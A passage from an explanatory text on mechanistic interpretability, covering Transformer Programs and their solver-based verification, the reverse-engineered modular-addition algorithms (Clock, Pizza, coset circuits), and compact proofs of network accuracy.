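The layer-1 head copies the previous token to each position. The layer-2 head then looks for an earlier position where the copied token equals the current token.

| Position | Token | Copied by layer 1 | Match found by layer 2 | Copied by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | start marker | none | start marker |
| 2 | 1 | a | | |
| 3 | b | 1 | none | start marker |
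| 4 | 2 | b | | |
| 5 | b | 2 | position 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | | |
| 7 | a | 2 | position 2 | 1 |

The token at position 7 is a, and layer 1 has stored an a only at position 2. Layer 2 copies the token at position 2, which is 1, the right answer. Elhage and colleagues described this two-step mechanism, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers in 2021. The code also makes position 9 copy from position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, because there is no later position to use the result.

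### Longer inputs and unintuitive programs

The program above got every answer right on a held-out test set. Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on the seven RASP tasks of Weiss and colleagues, with inputs of up to 8 tokens, or 16 for parentheses. The best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five tasks. They got 98.4% right on the double histogram and 75.7% on listing tokens by frequency.

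Transformer Programs became less accurate when the vocabulary size and maximum length both increased to 16. Standard transformers got worse too, but in the hardest setting they were more than 50 percentage points ahead. Friedman and colleagues mostly blame training, because for many of these tasks they could write by hand a perfect Transformer Program that training failed to find.

They studied this on string reversal, which needs only two layers with one head each. Trained from random starting values, a network of that size got about 24% of tokens right. When they set the heads' variables and matching rules and the MLP's input variables by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. Accuracy was between 14% and 20% when they left only the choice of the layer-2 head's variables to training, and about 95% when they left only the choice of the MLP's variables. Training therefore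 seems to have the most trouble finding where to attend.

The programs that training finds can be strange. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines with more than 99% accuracy. At the first two output positions, one of its heads searches the input for a 1, and at the next four it searches for a 4. If the head finds the number, the classifier becomes more likely to output it at that position. The program combines many such clues, and nothing in it resembles a sorting routine a programmer would write. They concede that learned programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive", and suggest reading the larger ones as collections of separate functions rather than as one algorithm.

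### Whole answers, and a program that can't say seven

Friedman and colleagues counted correct tokens, which gives partial credit to wrong answers. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks and also counted the answers that were entirely correct. The table gives their results, in percent, for the network selected as best on each task.

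| Task | Correct tokens | Correct whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Parentheses, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Parentheses, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |

The addition problems used numbers of only one or two digits, and the hints were letters marking each digit's place. A program that gets three quarters of its tokens right can still be nearly useless for addition.

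Even programs with perfect test scores made errors. The histogram task is to output, for each symbol, how often it occurs in the input. When the input was seven copies of the symbol 4, the program output six at every position. Because the program was readable, Lee and colleagues could find the cause. At each 4, the relevant head selects every position that holds a 4, including its own, and adds one for each, which correctly gives seven. But the classifier can only choose among the labels 1 to 6, because no training example had required a seven. Testing did not reveal the error because only 6 of the 335,922 possible inputs consist of seven identical symbols.

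Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same size on all 335,922 inputs and found 42 errors. It failed on all 6 inputs that needed a seven, but also on 36 of the 216 in which a symbol occurred six times. It already had a label for six, so the missing label for seven explained only some of the errors. They added training examples with high counts and retrained five networks from scratch. All five were right on every input. They checked the discretized networks here rather than the printed Python, though the two should agree by construction.

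One of the retrained programs is correct but works quite indirectly. When the input is seven copies of 4, its classifier adds up the following scores at the first position.

| Contribution | Score for "6" | Score for "7" |
|---|---|---|
| The count, 7 | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| The sum of the counts at all seven positions, 49 | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count of seven alone favours the answer six. The program gets the right answer, seven, because it also adds the seven counts together, and their sum of 49 tips the total.

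The same remedy worked less well on other tasks. For sorting, Lee and colleagues had to retrain about 30 times to get one network that sorted all 19,530 possible inputs correctly. For addition, the share of answers that were entirely correct rose from 2.73% to 76.30% after they changed the mix of number lengths, the amount of data and the size of the network. The improved program still makes mistakes, such as answering 31 for 19 + 22.

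Frequency ranking also produced the hardest program to understand. The one the researchers examined has 2,145 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs. For one input, it returned the most common symbol twice, and they traced this to a correct count that the classifier weighted badly. They could explain individual errors this way, but they couldn't work out how the program ranks symbols.

### Checking programs with a solver

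Lee and colleagues also used an existing tool that translates a Transformer Program and a definition of its task into logical constraints. The solver Z3 then searches for an input of a given length on which the program violates the definition. If Z3 finds one, they run the Python code on that input to confirm the error. If Z3 proves that none exists, the program is correct for every input of that length, provided the translation is accurate.

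Solver checks and direct runs found errors in the best programs for six of the nine tasks. The reversal program got 99.79% of whole answers right in testing, but it turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Only the histogram, sorting and double histogram programs passed.

The method quickly becomes slow as inputs get longer. For the double histogram, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of six symbols. With seven symbols it hadn't finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length instead. Testing every input also soon becomes impractical, because each additional symbol multiplies the number of inputs by six.

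Better solvers may help. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP, into Lustre, a language with highly optimized verification tools. They also learn C-RASP programs from examples by local search, without training a transformer first.

### Accuracy lost at discretization

The network matches the program exactly only after every mixture has become a single choice. Until then, a head may use an average of several variables, and later components may depend on that average.

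Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost on addition when a network is converted to code. At epoch 71, a network still using mixtures got 90.50% of whole answers right, but the Python program extracted at that point got only 14.16%. They scored the Python only on the digits of the answer, which is slightly more lenient, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap. Continuing to lower the temperature helped only in part, and the network ended at 56.12% after 500 epochs.

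On the double histogram task, five networks that differed only in their random starting values all scored above 99.89% while they used mixtures, but their final scores were 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%. Someone who wants a good program therefore has to train several networks and keep the best.

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, tried to make this training easier. As the temperature falls, their method moves to a formula that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. They also made the attention heads more flexible. They report 91.8% of tokens correct on the double histogram, up from 66.8%, and 80.8% on frequency ranking, up from 76.4%, with shorter programs on every RASP task. The 66.8% comes from their own rerun of the original method; Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4%. When Lee and colleagues tested their own implementation of the changes on frequency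 ranking, average token accuracy fell from 82% to 65%.

### The Discrete Transformer

Lookup tables and lists of matching rules make programs long. Zhang, Bi and colleagues aim for short formulas instead in *Weights to Code* (ICML 2026). In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single real number. Attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and each small MLP computes one number from two others. Training again narrows each mixture of options to a single choice.

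They recover the program in three steps. For each attention head, they test whether it always copies from a fixed distance back or always copies the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits the data. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its rule or formula and dropping variables with very small weights.

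One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. With $x$ for the current bit and $y$ for the previous one, the extracted code computes

$$v = 3.57\,(y-0.41)(x-0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,y$$

after combining two heads that both copy $y$. Multiplying this out gives about $0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01$. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to $x + y - 2xy$, which is exactly right for bits.

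Programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, a 2024 method for recurrent networks, did so on 21. The Discrete Transformer also produced close fits on five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't handle. Its accuracy was only 0.02 on simulating motion in a magnetic field and 0.67 on dividing binary numbers by three. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rule doesn't fit the formula language, such as recognising palindromes.

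Unlike the original Transformer Programs, this method does not convert the network exactly. The formulas are fitted to recorded data, so their agreement with the network has to be measured. Some of the code also depends on the length of the training sequences. The program for a running sum takes the next number to add from exactly nine positions back, because every training input had ten numbers. With inputs of a different length, it would add the wrong numbers, although the rule a person reads from it, "add the next number to the total", would still be correct.

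### What the guarantee costs

A Transformer Program meets two requirements for a decompiled program, faithfulness and coverage, by design. Once the network is discretized, its Python code agrees with it on every input up to the maximum length, so researchers don't have to estimate either property from samples. The guarantee doesn't cover the better-performing soft network from earlier in training, or any transformer trained in the usual way. To get code for a capable model this way, developers would have to train it under these restrictions from the start.

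The restrictions exclude some useful operations. A rule that pairs each query value with one key value can't directly express "attend to everything smaller than this". Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several key values per query and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand. Tables also grow quickly. The frequency-ranking program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand needs a table with roughly $N^V$ entries for $N$ positions and $V$ symbols, or about 262,000 for eight positions and six symbols. They don't claim this is the smallest solution.

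All these networks are small. Friedman and colleagues used up to three layers with eight heads each, and Lee and colleagues used up to six layers with 16 heads or four layers with 24 heads. Most of the Discrete Transformers had one or two layers. Researchers have trained larger language models under the milder restriction that most weights are zero, but those models don't convert to code automatically.

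Friedman and colleagues limited their natural-language experiments to labelling words and sentences. They used a vocabulary of 10,000 words, for which a table of all word pairs would need 100 million entries. Their network for finding names in news articles instead represents each word with four learned variables, each with 32 possible values, so a table covering two variables needs only 1,024 entries. One value groups words like "at" and "In". An attention head copies this variable from the previous word, and when it has that value, the program is more likely to label the current word as a place.

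This program had an F1 score of 76.1, which penalizes both missed names and false alarms. A standard transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. The standard transformer was also small and had no pretraining beyond its initial word vectors, so the comparison doesn't show that Transformer Programs can match a modern language model.

Friedman and colleagues also tested sentence classification, with these accuracies in percent:

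| Task | Word counts only | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film review | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

On three of the four tasks, a model that ignores word order scores within about one point of the Transformer Program, so only the question task gives much evidence of what the program's attention adds. None of these programs generates text. Lai-Dang and colleagues repeated the language tasks in 2025 with similar accuracy and mostly shorter programs, but still listed larger models and tasks as an unsolved problem.

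## Modular addition: an algorithm reverse-engineered by hand

Friedman and colleagues could read their networks because they had restricted them before training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer without such restrictions to do addition modulo 113, then worked out from its weights how it did this. Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

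### The jump from memorizing to generalizing

The transformer has one layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, no layer normalization, and about 226,000 weights. Its input is a sequence such as "100 20 =", and at the equals sign it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 inputs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

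The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorized the training pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it grokking. By the end of training, the network had evidently learned a general method for adding from the examples alone.

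### Adding numbers by adding angles

The method that Nanda and colleagues found turns numbers into angles. For a whole number $k$, which they call a frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding stores each input number $a$ as $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which is a point on a circle at the angle $wa$. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs by the trigonometric identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

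$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This gives the point at the angle $w(a+b)$. Numbers that differ by 113 have angles that differ by whole turns, so they land on the same point, and the network never has to subtract 113. Finally, each possible answer $c$ gets the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The output weights alone can do this last step, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, so the $c$ that equals $a+b$ modulo 113 gets the highest score.

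The arithmetic is easy to follow with a smaller modulus, such as 7. For $a=3$ and $b=5$, the right answer is then 1. At frequency 1, one step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°.

| Quantity | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 3$ | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| $b = 5$ | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| $a + b$, from the identities | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |

The cosine in the last row, for example, is (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623. The seven answers then get these scores:

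| $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

### Why one frequency is not enough

With modulus 7, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the nearest wrong answers. With modulus 113, the points are much closer together, and the margin shrinks to 1 − cos(2π/113), or about 0.0015. Changing the frequency $k$ doesn't help because 113 is prime, so a different $k$ only rearranges the same 113 points around the circle.

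The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities. To make the right answer 100 times as likely as its nearest rival, the network would have to multiply these scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, but Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

The network instead adds up the scores from several frequencies. Every frequency gives the right answer a score of 1, but the wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to another. The table shows the network's five frequencies and the scores they give to the right answer and to the answers that are 8 and 16 too high.

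| Frequency | Right answer | 8 too high | 16 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from one that is 8 too high, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a whole turn. Frequency 35 puts the same wrong answer on the opposite side of the circle. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer totals 5 and no wrong answer totals more than 2.59. The margin is therefore 2.41, and doubling the scores is enough for the 100-to-1 ratio.

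### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to express the embedding matrix as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used the five in the table. Without some periodic structure, the weights would have been spread over all 56.

They then found that ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix from the MLP's neurons to the scores with an error below 0.55% of its size. Under the algorithm, the MLP should supply these waves with $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$. Those functions account for 93% to 98% of the variance in what it actually supplies.

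The final formula is the sum of $\alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies. The network produces about 1.44 million scores across all inputs, and the formula explains 95% of their variance with five fitted numbers, the $\alpha_k$.

Nanda and colleagues also tested their account with ablations, which remove or replace parts of the network. The table gives the loss on unseen pairs, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of 4.73.

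| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 of the 512 neurons replaced by fitted formulas in one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| All scores replaced by the five-frequency formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything but the five frequencies removed from the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Everything but the ten waves removed from the MLP's output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The ten waves removed from the MLP's output | 5.27 |

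Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting values, used the same method but with three or four frequencies each (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one case). Constants extracted from one network therefore don't describe another.

The result fits in a few lines of Python, where `alpha` holds the five fitted numbers:

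```
def answer(a, b):
    scores = [sum(alpha[k] * cos(2*pi*k*(a + b - c) / 113)
                  for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52))
              for c in range(113)]
    return scores.index(max(scores))
```

This program gives the same answer as the network on every unseen pair. The network must have answered all of them correctly, because its average loss is below 0.00008, the least that a single mistake would produce. The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and its loss is about a fifth of the network's, so it is a cleaned-up approximation of the network.

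Anyone who knew the task could have written `(a + b) % 113`, which is shorter than the recovered algorithm and gives the same answers. The researchers learned from the weights how the network computes those answers.

### How the method forms during training

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of the method was present at earlier stages of training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can do by memorization.

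| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first period, the network memorizes the training pairs. In the second, it builds the general method and relies on it more and more, but its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes. That accuracy improves suddenly in the third period, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that had been interfering.

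Weight decay seems to favour the general method because, unlike a memorized table, the method doesn't grow with the number of training pairs. In line with this, the network generalized immediately when it trained on at least 60% of all pairs, and failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs when it trained on 10% or 20%. With modulus 53, where there is less to memorize, the network generalized only after Nanda and colleagues made weight decay five times as strong. The network never generalized without weight decay or another suitable form of regularization.

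Restricted and excluded loss can't predict when a network will generalize, because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. It also describes Varma and colleagues' (2023) explanation, in which memorizing and generalizing circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted two further effects in training.

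*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026) found signs of the method in networks that never generalize. The networks were MLPs trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40% of answers right. Idealized networks built from the phase of each neuron's main wave, meaning how far the wave is shifted, got 95.8% right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there.

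This result also shows that a decompiling method that tidies up the weights can recover an algorithm that the network contains in some form but doesn't successfully use. A program built from those phases would do modular addition very well but would badly misdescribe what the network does.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply $\cos(wa)$ by $\cos(wb)$. An attention head outputs a weighted average and an MLP neuron only cuts off negative values, so it isn't obvious where the multiplication happens.

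Attention provides part of the answer. The heads almost ignore the equals sign, so each one divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on $a$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \gamma(\cos(wa) - \cos(wb))$ for some constant $\gamma$, apart from a shift in the angles, and that $b$ gets the rest. If the head copies the cosine of whichever number it attends to, its output is

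$$\tfrac12\big(\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\big) + \gamma\big(\cos(wa)-\cos(wb)\big)^2$$

Expanding the square gives the term $-2\gamma\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$, which contains the product the network needs. Only two of the four heads work this way, for frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly make the embedded numbers larger, so the MLP must compute the products for the remaining three frequencies.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to the same weight everywhere. Both placed the numbers on circles, but the ones with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza. They call the original algorithm the Clock.

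The Pizza starts with the midpoint between the two input points. By the formulas for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right)$$

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network only has to identify that line. It needs to double the angle and treat the two ends of the line alike. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. Two MLP neurons can compute an absolute value, one for positive inputs and one for negative.

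In the example with modulus 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is (−0.562, −0.270). The difference between the absolute values of its coordinates is 0.29, which stands in for the cosine. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.38, which stands in for the sine. The point (0.29, 0.38) has an angle of 52.7°, close to 51.4°, the angle of the correct answer, 1. That answer gets a score of 0.48, and the next-highest scores are 0.31 and 0.29. The trained networks use a more complicated version of this approximation, with more terms.

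The Pizza's score for $c$ is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are, and it causes problems when they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and barely indicates a direction. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles corrects this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of a network's circles, it got 32.8% of answers right, compared with 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

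The extra factor also let the researchers test which algorithm the fixed-attention network used. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75.5%. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have accepted 75% as a decent fit, attributed the rest to noise, and settled on the wrong mechanism.

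Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the algorithm that networks learned changed rather sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. All the networks had the same training data and perfect accuracy, so neither could have shown which algorithm a network had learned.

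Many networks fit neither description. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular embeddings. The others arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues mostly left for later analysis. Nanda and colleagues had found variants of their algorithm in every network they examined that was trained with weight decay and generalized. The difference may come partly from how strictly each group defined a circle, but it suggests that studying one network closely can make its algorithm look more universal than it is.

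### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set whose elements combine much as rotations do, so that it doesn't matter where the brackets go and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects form a group, in which combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other.

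*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use the same algorithm for all groups. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element $a$ so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

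For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, twice the earlier score. The sines and cosines would then be one case of a general method.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on an MLP that combines permutations of five objects. The traces for two kinds of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and using only these traces reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the larger component of the product $\rho(a)\rho(b)$ from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They found similar patterns for seven groups, in MLPs and transformers, although the networks differed in which matrices they used and how many.

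Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of MLP on permutations of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They explain the networks with cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Modulo 6, for example, the pairs {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. All permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 also form a coset.

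One type of neuron checks whether two permutations in a row move the object in place 5 to place 1. They do if the second permutation fills place 1 from the place where the first permutation put the object. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5. It takes the number for the place from which the second permutation fills place 1, and subtracts the number for the place where the first permutation puts the object. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and the combined permutation belongs to the coset. If the second permutation fills place 1 from place 4 instead, the result is −2 − 2 = −4, and the combined permutation is not in the coset.

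Because neurons cut off negative values, a second neuron with opposite signs is needed to detect results such as −4. The 25 possible checks of this kind, one for each pair of places, together identify any of the 120 permutations. The network adds, subtracts and tests for zeros, without multiplying matrices.

Among 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, over 99.2% of the neurons responded at least partly by coset. Stander and colleagues removed the remaining neurons from the 128 networks, and 126 of them lost no accuracy. They also changed the networks in ways for which their account predicts the result:

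| Change | Prediction from cosets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | Fails | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | Fails, because the numbers no longer cancel | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | No effect | 100% |
| Replace the cut-off with an absolute value | Works at least as well | 100%, with lower loss |

The last result is the most telling, because Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm gives no reason to expect that changing the activation function after training would improve a network. With an absolute value, each neuron can check for zero without a partner.

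Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues prove that if neurons respond to cosets of the kind they observed, the scores will also correlate with traces. Ablating the matrix components couldn't separate the two accounts, because both imply that those components matter. Stander and colleagues needed considerable effort to find out why the two analyses disagreed, even with advantages that nobody has with a language model, such as access to every possible input. They recommend treating a proposed mechanism as a theory until experiments have tested it thoroughly.

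I think their interventions make the coset account the better supported of the two. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later described the networks in terms of another structure, the ρ-set circuit, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and tested their description with mathematical proofs about the networks.

### One algorithm behind the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because 7 × 13 = 91 and 7 and 13 share no factor other than 1. The numbers in this range that leave a given remainder form a coset,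 and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

A neuron with a wave of frequency 11 can do something similar for addition modulo 66. Since 66/11 = 6, the wave repeats every six numbers, and the neuron responds equally to all numbers in the same coset, meaning those with the same remainder after division by 6. A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind. But a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers, which is why it barely separated the right answer from one that is 8 too high. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of nearly equivalent numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together single out one answer.

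They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that $m$ frequencies are picked at random for modulus $n$, with equal weights. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right side is about 5.2, so six random frequencies give a margin above 0.6 at least nine times out of ten. A modulus ten times as large requires only about two more frequencies. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

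McCracken and colleagues studied MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including Clock and Pizza versions. In the first layer, a single wave described most neurons well. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves, accuracy generally stayed the same, although the deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. For modulus 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which supports the link to the theorem.

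The case for one algorithm across all groups is weaker. Their own experiments cover only modular addition, and for permutations they rely on Stander and colleagues. They say they haven't explored the groups in between. They also can't explain why one-layer MLPs without a trained embedding use every available frequency, while those with an embedding or another layer use only a handful.

A description that covers both the Clock and the Pizza must leave out what distinguishes them. A program specified only as "combine several approximate cosets" wouldn't reproduce the Pizza's low scores for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. The abstract description is more useful for explaining why different networks succeed, but the differences matter when replacing a particular network with code that behaves the same way, including where the network's confidence is low.

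Researchers were still studying this task in 2026. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found that a model that generates images of the answers also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities. In October, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* examined why training selects waves, noting that a network's ability to represent addition with waves doesn't imply that training has to find them.

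### What the recovery depended on

Researchers recovered an algorithm they didn't already know from a transformer trained in the ordinary way on modular addition, whereas Tracr compiles programs that someone has already written. Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed unexpected periodic patterns inside the network, and Nanda worked out from the weights what they were for. The resulting formula is short enough to check by hand.

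Modular addition made the network much easier to reverse-engineer. The task has an exact mathematical structure, and Fourier analysis was already the standard tool for it, so the researchers could express the weights as combinations of waves and see that only a few waves mattered. They could also run the network on every possible input. Language models offer neither advantage. Researchers have also found sinusoidal representations of numbers in language models, but numbers are a small part of what these models process.

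Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods. They are also unsure whether people could understand explanations of everything a large model does, even if such explanations exist. Their network had about 226,000 weights and performed one task, yet researchers spent the next several years revising the account of how such networks work.

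## Proving a network's accuracy from its reverse-engineered mechanism

Ablations couldn't settle whether permutation networks multiply matrices or use cosets. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. People who understand how a network works should be able to prove a lower bound on its accuracy with much less computation than running it on every input. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a bound closer to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out criteria for good explanations in interpretability and treats such proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

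### What counts as a proof

Two kinds of proof require no understanding of how a network works. One proves only that its accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives its exact accuracy but becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With the numbers 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers, and each additional number multiplies this by 64.

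Gross and colleagues' proofs have two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation on a network's weights never overestimates the network's accuracy, whatever the weights are. The second is a record of a computer running that calculation on a particular network. The theorem is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The calculation assumes the worst case for accuracy wherever the explanation doesn't specify what part of the network does.

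Their task is to output the largest number in a list. The right answer is by definition `max(numbers)`, so a lower bound on a network's accuracy is also a lower bound on how often this one-line program agrees with the network.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers on lists of four numbers. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy over all possible lists is 99.92%.

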